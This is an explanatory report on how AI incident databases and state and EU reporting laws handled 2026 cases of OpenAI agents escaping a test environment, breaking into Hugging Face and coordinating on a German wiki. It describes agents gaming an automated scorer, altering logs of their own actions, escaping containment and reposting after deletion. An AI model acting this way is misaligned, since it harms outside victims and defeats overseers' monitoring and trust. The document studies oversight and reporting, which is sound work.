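# AI incident databases and reporting rules as safeguards against misattributed warning shots

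## What does it mean to misattribute an AI warning shot?

An AI warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that gives evidence of a much larger danger from AI and could prompt action against it. Some people who worry about advanced AI hope for such events because they think a small disaster would persuade governments to act before a large one. This assumes that people would recognise the event for what it was, which they may not. Investigators can blame a faulty update for a harm that AI caused, name the wrong company, or find the right cause but dismiss it as unimportant.

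Two kinds of institution might help. An incident database is a public catalogue of AI incidents, which its editors usually compile from news reports and submissions. A reporting regime is a set of rules on who must or may report which events, to whom, how fast and with what content. Both already exist, and 2026 supplied two events to test them on. In each, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acted on other people's systems without instruction. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.)

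### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents and hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. An AI hazard is an event in which an AI system could plausibly have led to harm but has not. The monitor's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an incident entry because developers reported losing their data. *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is a hazard entry because the company had warned of a credible risk but nobody had yet been harmed.

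A near miss is narrower than a hazard because it includes only events that almost caused harm, where luck or a safeguard prevented it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* describes a case that nearly fits this definition, in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

A warning shot can fall under any of these headings, because an event counts as one based on the evidence it provides, not the damage it does. People may learn a great deal from an event that only takes up some of one volunteer's evenings, and nothing from a serious accident with a familiar cause.

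Attribution means establishing which system caused an event, who ran it and why it acted as it did. Misattribution means getting any of these wrong, including blaming AI for something it did not cause. In an ordinary computer break-in, identifying the culprit mostly completes the investigation, because the culprit's aims explain the act. When an AI agent acts without instruction, identifying the company that runs it does not explain the act, because the company may be as surprised as the victim. Investigators still need to establish why the agent acted, because the reason determines what the event is evidence of. A break-in ordered by a criminal is evidence about crime, while one that nobody ordered is evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the system's developers or users intended.

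### Why a warning might not register

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that, by default, a would-be warning shot leads to confusion, misattribution or normalisation. She reasons that AI's role in causing the harm is not clear at the time, and that people with no prior understanding of the danger lack a framework for interpreting the event.

In one imagined case, an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units decides that costs and suffering would fall if the patients died, and it kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad firmware update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time an investigation finds the true cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Those who accept the finding may still disagree about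 its implications, and the next such event worries people less because they have heard of one before.

In her view, a warning shot works only if it gives people information that they already know would confirm the danger, in a form they can recognise quickly, and points to a next step. So most of the work is explaining to people, before the event, what it would mean.

The hospital case is a thought experiment, and it does not establish how often events would unfold this way. Her real examples are different. In an experiment at Anthropic, another AI developer, researchers observed a form of deceptive behaviour that many in the field had agreed beforehand would be grounds for stopping. Experts then argued over whether it was quite what they had had in mind. Nobody there doubted that AI was the cause. They disagreed about what the behaviour meant, and a better investigation of its cause would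 not have resolved that disagreement.

It helps, then, to pull the process apart. Before an event can serve as a warning, people have to get through roughly six steps:

1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. Someone links it to an AI system.
3. Someone finds the operator, the company or person who ran the system.
4. Someone explains why the system behaved as it did.
5. Someone who knows this makes it known outside.
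6. Other people judge it important.

The steps don't always happen in this order (a victim may go public before anyone has found the operator), but each can go wrong, and four kinds of error result. If people stall at the first or second step, they miss AI's role entirely. At the second step, they can also blame AI for a human mistake or an ordinary software fault. At the third, they can name the wrong system or developer. At the fourth or sixth, they can identify the cause correctly but misjudge its significance.

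Silence at the fifth step leaves everyone outside with any error they had already made, though it is not itself an error of judgement. Simply making people more or less suspicious of AI can't fix both kinds of error, because the more readily they suspect it, the fewer real cases they will miss and the more false ones they will announce.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to use. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model did most of it, and a released one, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives most of the dates:

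- Late May: a team inside OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they should not.
- 27 June: a security alert leads staff to the agents' message board. The on-call responders advise that the test need not stop.
- 5 July: after an outage, responders find signs of an administrator-level break-in on an internal service and take it offline. Testing resumes on 7 July.
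- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, with the model behind it unknown.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: another alert goes off inside OpenAI. Nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: the two companies compare findings, and these match.
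- 21 July: OpenAI states publicly that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face did well on the first two steps. After reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events, its staff described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published within days of the break-in. They said openly that they did not know who the operator was. But they raised only two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions, and they referred throughout to an "attacker". A reader on 16 July would have taken the incident as a lesson about criminals using AI, when five days later the same facts pointed to a leading developer's control of its own tests.

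The discovery on 20 July was partly luck. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents set off the 19 July alert by separately targeting OpenAI's own infrastructure, not through the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating that activity, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI without help, though it is unclear how long that would have taken.

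When the earlier signs appeared, OpenAI's staff already knew that the agents were AI and whose they were, but they didn't understand what the behaviour meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the episode a "warning shot", reports that the leaders handling the 5 July response were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication, though another team had seen such activity in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The error is easier to see in hindsight. On 27 June the responders saw agents apparently hacking in a hacking test, and understandably let the test run. Still, OpenAI's staff made the fourth error, identifying the cause correctly but misjudging the significance, even though they were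 better informed than anyone else.

Explaining the behaviour took longer than finding the operator. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had broken in to get the solutions. Five weeks later, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could already produce the answers. They said the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as honestly obtained, and spent part of their effort altering the logs of their own actions. In its August post, OpenAI agrees that most of the agents already had the right answer, but it still gives looking up solutions online as a primary driver.

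Doctoring the record to get past a checker is concealment, and it is evidence of a more serious problem than copying an answer, which is a familiar kind of cheating. The outside account is also limited. METR and Redwood Research had three people on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and they looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their brief did not cover the signs missed in May and June.

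### DseWiki, May to September 2026

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. It was close to dead, with about twenty edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents, working on timed web research tasks, began writing to it and used it to pass each other answers and advice. Most of the dates below come from that article and from Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*:

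- 24 May: the agents make their first posts on the wiki.
- 2 June: a moderator notices what looks like spam and starts deleting it.
- 16 June: the traffic surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- 21 June: visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco begin to browse the site. The edits stop the next day, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July.
- Late August: outside researchers come across the posts and identify them as the work of AI agents.
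- 4 September: the researchers publish, and Reuters reports the story.
- 5 September: OpenAI confirms that the agents were its own.

The moderator took the first step within nine days but never took the second. According to Business Today (2026), the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time, tens of hours in all. "Spam" was a sensible name for a flood of unwanted posts on a dormant site, but it was also the error of overlooking AI's role, even though the posters openly referred to themselves and each other as agents.

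The researchers were searching the internet for stray AI agents because of the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas the moderator had no such reason to look. Recognising that intrusion led to the discovery of another event that had gone unrecognised, which fits Elmore's point about preparation.

Identifying the operator from outside was harder. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, reports three clues. About half the agents had given themselves names that suggested OpenAI, much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud servers, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly. The first two clues are weak because anyone can pick a name and Microsoft has many customers. The visits are stronger evidence, mainly because the edits stopped a day after the visits began. Even so, the case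 was circumstantial until OpenAI confirmed it.

Volunteers who kept searching found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* notes that most of the new sites had not been traced to any company, and that much of the activity lacked independent confirmation. Some of it could turn out to be ordinary spam, and blaming AI for it would be the opposite mistake.

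If the visitors of 21 June were OpenAI staff who understood what they saw, then people inside the company knew which system and operator were involved almost eleven weeks before the public did. OpenAI has not settled the point. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that officials had learned of the episode weeks before publication and kept quiet. Four described resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, to a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, observed that the company's 5 September statement did not disclose what it had known or when, and that no US law required it to make the episode public.

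OpenAI explained its silence by saying that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to write up in publications about its models, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face incident as a security breach. Nobody had broken into a company's production systems this time, so on that view there was no incident to announce. But when agents organise themselves on a stranger's website and put up backup copies after a human deletes their pages, their behaviour is informative even if it does little damage. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the case immediately.

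### What a record and a duty to report might change

The hypothesis to test is that a standing public record of AI incidents, together with a duty to report them, would shorten or correct these steps. The record would mainly help people link an event to AI and judge its importance. With one, the wiki's moderator, or anyone the moderator asked, could have compared the strange posts with earlier cases. The duty to report would fall on the party that can name the operator at once and has the logs needed to explain the behaviour.

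Incident databases contain mistakes. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), for example, dates the start of the activity to May 2023, three years too early. A database that relies on news reports also cannot list incidents that no journalist has found. A duty to report works only if somebody inside the company recognizes that an event is worth reporting, and the responders of 27 June let the test continue even though they could see the agents' messages. For the hypothesis to hold, databases would have to identify causes correctly often enough to guide the next investigator, and reporting rules would have to cover events like the wiki episode and reveal who ran the system and why it acted as it did.

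## Do public incident databases get the cause right?

Two of the main public catalogues of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, which people edit by hand, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost entirely automated. Both list OpenAI as the operator behind the Hugging Face break-in and the DseWiki posts, but they could do so only after OpenAI or journalists had made the link. The human editors handle dates and details more carefully than the software does. Neither catalogue explains much about why the agents acted as they did.

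### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, began the database in late 2018 as a spreadsheet. The aviation and nuclear power industries had long kept records of their failures so that engineers could learn from them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls that AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had kept such records for AI. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, helped him at first. He and others later founded the Responsible AI Collaborative to run the database.

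In the workshop slides *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) rejects "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" as alternatives to "incidents" because they leave out harm that somebody intended. At the time of the slides, in May 2026, the AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports. A report is a single article or document, and several can describe one incident. By mid-November the incident numbers on the database's front page had reached 1828, which is a rough guide to the total number of incidents.

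Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which encourages people to do so even when they doubt that an event qualifies. Its site lists two editors who resolve submissions, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. They look for an alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played some part. If the event is new to the database, they give it its own number. Otherwise, they attach the report to the existing incident.

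Every record has a standard line on who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. The word "alleged" keeps the editors from claiming more than their sources do, but it appears both when a company has admitted responsibility and when nobody has investigated. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in in July, but its role is still "alleged". Titles show more clearly where a claim comes from. In the title of incident 1552, for example, a Tesla driver "reportedly said" that driver assistance was on during a fatal crash at a Texas home. Readers can see that the claim comes from the driver, who has an obvious motive to blame the car.

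If the same system later causes the same kind of harm in the same way, the editors can file the repeat as a "variant" of the first incident. Unlike an ordinary incident, a variant doesn't need a published report. Outside groups also classify the incidents using schemes the database calls taxonomies. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers harm, and another, Goals, Methods and Failures, covers technical causes.

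In practice Atherton finds most of the material himself. The site credits him with 902 new incidents, against 156 from anonymous submitters and 93 from the next named person. His reading therefore shapes the database, and he is open about this. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how reports of faked election videos in Kosovo led him to work backwards through the local press, where he found a cluster of Kosovan incidents. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Of the 148 incidents he covers, added from May to July 2026, 27 are scams and only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Some of those 11 involve criminals using AI.

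### What the editors find difficult

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed the collection when it held just over 750 incidents. They presented their study, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2025. They picked out incidents that were hard to record under the editing rules, grouped them by type of difficulty, and looked at how well the two taxonomies could classify them. They did not check a sample of records against the facts, so the study explains how errors can arise but does not measure how common they are.

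Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, and hard to say when the harm stopped, since many children went into foster care. Other incidents recur, such as crashes involving the same car model, and the reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell their causes apart. Harm can also be so diffuse that no individual victim stands out, as when YouTube reportedly recommended more election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the result.

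The fourth difficulty, missing knowledge, matters most for attribution. The editors work from press coverage, lawsuits and public statements, which seldom describe how the system works internally. Paeth and colleagues argue that even a legal duty to report would leave gaps, because developers may not have the facts either. A customer may have modified the system, and logs may be incomplete, corrupted or destroyed. At Hugging Face, if METR and Redwood Research are right, the agents altered the logs.

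An AI system caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. If that were enough to reject a causal claim, it would rule out nearly all accident investigation. The study doesn't go that far, and it points out that similar uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

One recommendation is to record uncertainty about an incident's cause. Under the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", keep the passage that supports it and record their reasoning. A later editor can then upgrade or downgrade the judgement. This suits possible warning shots well because the first explanation is often provisional. But at the time of the study, annotators had applied the scheme to only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. CSET's taxonomy had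 been applied to 214, and better definitions and examples had reduced disagreement between its annotators but not eliminated it.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's definitions of incident and hazard, published in May 2024, cover injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or related legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event's label therefore depends on how bad it was or might have been, regardless of what it shows about the system.

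According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an entry comes about in five steps:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and passes on the events that involve AI.
2. A small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
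3. The same models label each article separately, and the event takes whichever label is most common among its articles.
4. Another OpenAI model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, chosen by the ranking of the outlets that ran them.
5. That model compares the event with the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar. It either joins the event to one of them or opens a new entry.

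The database takes in about 1,000 events each day. Its methodology puts the daily output at around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another.

This design makes causes hard to get right. The vote in the third step measures agreement among journalists, who may all be relying on one press release. The software writes the summary when it first adds the entry, and it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that anything later is likely to end up as a separate event. Causes tend to take longer to emerge. OpenAI took five days to come forward after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the outside account of the agents' motives followed five weeks later.

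The OECD does not independently verify the news it draws on. Its methodology includes no accuracy measurements for the labels, summaries or grouping.

In February 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, a list of 29 criteria for describing AI incidents consistently across countries. The framework drew partly on the AI Incident Database's work, and McGregor credits the framework with starting the incident standards processes at two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO. The monitor's software fills in details based on the framework, such as the country, industry and people affected. The details closest to a cause are the system's business function and task, which describe what the system was for. Most of the Hugging Face entries list the task as "goal-driven organisation", which would fit almost any AI agent.

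An investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Newspapers rarely have any of these. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly under the framework. It also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which might provide better evidence of cause.

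### One break-in, thirteen records

Between late July and early September 2026, the monitor gained at least a dozen entries wholly or partly about the Hugging Face break-in, while the AI Incident Database has one.

The monitor was faster. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, a day before OpenAI came forward. It correctly attributes the break-in to an autonomous AI agent and names no operator. Several later entries are sound as well. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* names OpenAI and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) adds the unreleased research model. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) has the right dates, 11 to 13 July. Others contain mistakes:

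- 26 July: the OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) puts the break-in on 22 July, more than a week late.
- 28 July: the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) gives the system as ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product.
- 31 July: the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classes the events as a hazard because no harm had occurred. According to its summary, no agents left OpenAI's network, yet the same summary mentions breaches at Hugging Face and at Modal, another technology company.
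- 23 August: the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) groups models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together, so that a reader could conclude that all three companies' models had attacked Hugging Face.

The OECD also listed follow-up stories as separate incidents. *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) reports that the agent had also got into a Modal customer's account. *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) covers the company's decision to pause work. Anyone judging a trend by counting entries would count this one break-in about twelve times.

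An OECD entry from late August, *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face*, contradicts itself. The headline blames a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the summary says a Codex model escaped during trials of that feature. Yet the rationale below classes the event as a hazard because no harm has occurred. That is correct for Persistent Mode, which was still in testing according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), a summary of reporting by Wired. But the headline gives the wrong cause for the break-in, which OpenAI attributes mainly to an internal research model.

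Press coverage may explain the mix-up. *OpenAI quiere un Codex que no para nunca* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a Spanish article about the new feature, reminded readers of the break-in and noted that OpenAI had also called the model responsible for it "persistent". It is not known whether the monitor used that article, but a program summarising several like it could easily mistake the comparison for a cause. The error is misleading because it blames a product feature, which a company can drop, when the break-in raised doubts about how OpenAI contains its research models.

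Two of the monitor's entries give the wrong year for the DseWiki episode, which began in May 2026. One entry from early September puts the start in May 2023, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts the takeover in spring 2024. A reader who trusted these dates would think that much older and weaker agents had organised themselves this way, and that nobody had noticed for years. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) treats the wiki and Hugging Face incidents as one, although Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said they were unrelated. The OECD entry also describes the almost unused wiki as critical online infrastructure.

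These events were confusing and heavily covered. A few entries, as they stood in late August and early September, are not enough to estimate the error rate of a monitor that adds ten or more entries a day.

The hand-edited record is slower and better. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, Atherton dates the break-in to 11 July and explains that he inferred the date from Hugging Face's account. An earlier version, preserved in Japanese translation as the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026), includes a note that he created the record on 22 July, the day after OpenAI came forward. The record held eight reports then and later grew to twelve, with new notes on how the agents made nearly a million shortened links for the attack and tried to get past a robot-detection test. The notes separate what the agents attempted from what anyone has confirmed. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's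 agents took unsanctioned actions during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the editors gave that case its own number and linked it to this one.

The AI Incident Database's record of the wiki incident, *Incident 1668*, has the right starting date, 24 May 2026, and mentions that OpenAI disputes the word "hacking". However, it lists the wiki among the AI systems involved, and the Hugging Face record lists Hugging Face's own infrastructure, though both were victims.

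A more serious weakness is that the entry for incident 1604 contains little about the agents' motive. The description includes the agents' access to test solutions, which fits OpenAI's first explanation. The entry's twelve reports don't include the study by METR and Redwood Research, which describes the more troubling motive of fooling the scorer. Someone relying on the entry would know who ran the agents but could still accept the milder explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

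### Working from the news

Careful editing can't make up for information missing from the sources. The editors of the two catalogues could not have named OpenAI before 21 July, because Hugging Face had not yet done so. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission on 22 July, the same day Atherton opened his record.

Sources sometimes withhold details deliberately. Incident 1828 concerns agents that tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during tests by a firm called Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI withheld the names of the models "to avoid misattributing behavior", since it had not verified them itself. That was sensible, because a missing name is better than a guessed one. But until the models are named, nobody can compare what they did in these tests with their behaviour elsewhere.

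Incident 1668 could not have helped the wiki's moderator in June, because the Reuters story, TechCrunch article and OpenAI post it rests on all came later. Most of the volunteers' later finds consist of a handful of posts, according to Axios, and newspapers may never cover them. An editor can file a find as a variant without an outside report, but only if the editor knows that it shares a cause and a system with an earlier incident. For most of these sites, nobody has established who ran the agents. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would add their own records, but they haven't done so on the scale he wanted.

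Even so, late and incomplete records are useful. A news article usually keeps the attribution its author had on the day. Hugging Face's first disclosure describes an unknown attacker, but incident 1604 lists it beside OpenAI's admission. Atherton also revises titles as he goes back over older records, so he can correct a wrong cause.

A database also lets researchers study many incidents together. Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* uses the database's reports to identify six ways AI deployment leads to harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes a project that uses language models to sort the database's incidents, and the project's results have appeared in the 2026 World Disasters Report. Any wrong attribution in the original record may carry over into work like this.

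How much a reader can learn by comparing a strange event with others depends on which cases the catalogue lists with it. On the wiki's record, the editors chose one similar incident, in which agents linked to OpenAI reportedly repurposed a link shortener at Vanderbilt University. The site's automatic text matching added three more: a self-driving Uber killing a pedestrian, Uber cars running red lights, and a Wikipedia anti-vandalism bot getting stuck in a loop.

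## What must AI companies report, and would the reports show the cause?

Incident databases depend on news coverage, but a legal duty to report applies directly to the company that ran the system. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all imposed such duties on developers of the most powerful models. But a California official said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold in that state's law. OpenAI reported both 2026 events to EU authorities, though the public has learned very little from those filings.

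### CSET's proposal

In 2024, before any of the three states had acted, Georgetown's CSET proposed a broader system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could voluntarily report other incidents, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would get an easy channel of their own. All reports would go to a body independent of the company. The system would be "federated", meaning that one authority would set minimum requirements and other agencies would adapt them to their own fields.

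CSET argues from experience in other industries that no single reporting channel is enough. Healthcare relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Transport has boards that investigate root causes, and their findings inform safety measures.

In January 2025 CSET followed this with a standard template for the reports. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, drew it from twelve databases and documents about AI harm and from reporting systems in other industries. It has nine fields, several of which record how bad the harm was or what happened afterwards. Four could help establish the cause:

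- **Entities and individuals:** who provided, operated and deployed the system.
- **Mechanism of harm:** technical factors, such as a malfunction or security flaw, and separately human ones, such as misuse or weak governance.
- **Technical information:** the developer's own documents on the system, the model and its training data.
- **Context and circumstances:** what the system was for, and which safeguards were already in place.

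If OpenAI had filled in the "entities" field for the wiki episode, nobody would have had to infer the operator from agents' names and visitor logs. The "mechanism" field is harder to use. Dixon and Frase separate technical from human factors partly to tell deliberate harm from accidental harm. That works well enough when a driver abuses a car's autopilot, but an agent that breaks into another company to fool a scorer has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, and nobody has misused it. "Malfunction" would fit both OpenAI's account of the motive and the more worrying one from METR and Redwood Research. The template also has no field for activity logs, which investigators would need to choose between these accounts.

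Dixon and Frase accept that a first report will miss things, so they want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

They would make companies report near misses as well as incidents. Their example of a near miss is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. They would keep hazard reporting voluntary, because too many reports about merely unsafe conditions could overwhelm the system.

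### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined how nine American industries handle reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compare the systems on seven dimensions:

- the policy goal
- who submits and who receives reports
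- the type of incident
- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what the recipient does next

The goal of a reporting system limits most of its other design choices. A system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies to account for them, but few do both, because people are less willing to report mistakes they could be fined for. In aviation, NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for the regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railways copied the system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would also be hard to recruit, since they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details.

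Near misses supply most of the evidence in some fields. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and about 82% caused none. But industries mostly collect near-miss reports through voluntary systems and require reports only for serious harm, so CSET's proposal is stricter than normal practice. Stricter rules may be reasonable for AI. Aviation can still learn when some reports are missing, but only a handful of companies run the most capable AI agents, so if one company didn't report, most of the evidence could be missing.

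The nine industries also include examples of companies exploiting badly drawn reporting thresholds. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted, carmakers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed. A precise rule can also fail. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies did not disclose these thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

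### The rules on the books

The three state laws apply to "frontier developers", the companies that train the most powerful models. All three require a report of any "critical safety incident", a term that they define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four parts:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results.
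- A catastrophic risk comes about, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Office of Emergency Services |
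| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Little more than a date and brief summary | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with code of practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Commission template, including planned remedies | The Commission's AI Office |

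California and Illinois also require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois law is not yet fully in effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the date when developers must publish their safety frameworks, and appears to apply the same date to incident reports.

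California's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois rule is probably better for AI agents, because a company may suspect its own system well before it can prove anything.

The state reports would contain almost nothing about the cause. The California statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a developer to explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, but not why it happened. The developer may amend the report after learning more but doesn't have to. The most useful item in the report is whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A truthful answer in July would have ruled out an outside criminal as the culprit in the Hugging Face break-in.

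Arnold and Llerena compare these forms with questions that the researcher Stephen Casper asked after the break-in. He wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those on public models, and how much effort it took to stop the agents. Someone with the answers could judge whether the agents had behaved this way under unusual pressure or would do so again elsewhere. A developer could comply with the California law without answering any of these questions.

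### Hugging Face and DseWiki under the state laws

Nobody was injured at Hugging Face and the known financial damage was limited, so only the part of the definition about deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing within days of OpenAI's admission, divided it into three conditions, all of which an event must meet:

1. *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.* They thought this possible. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen information. But they might simply have used every available means, and nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide it.
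2. *It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.* This was arguably true. OpenAI was testing hacking skills on set tasks and, as far as anyone knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.
3. *The manner of it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.* They considered this the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with little financial harm is a long way from mass casualties.

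At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. His office added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That aim is reasonable because reports can easily overwhelm a regulator, but an attack on another company by agents acting without instruction is not a routine incident.

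METR and Redwood Research reported later that month that the agents had tampered with logs. Arnold and Llerena had lacked this evidence of concealment, and it makes the first condition look much easier to meet. But it came too late for a prompt report. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their findings on 20 July, so even California's 15-day limit would have run out on 4 August. If OpenAI had filed by then, it would presumably have given its first explanation, that the agents were trying to get the solutions.

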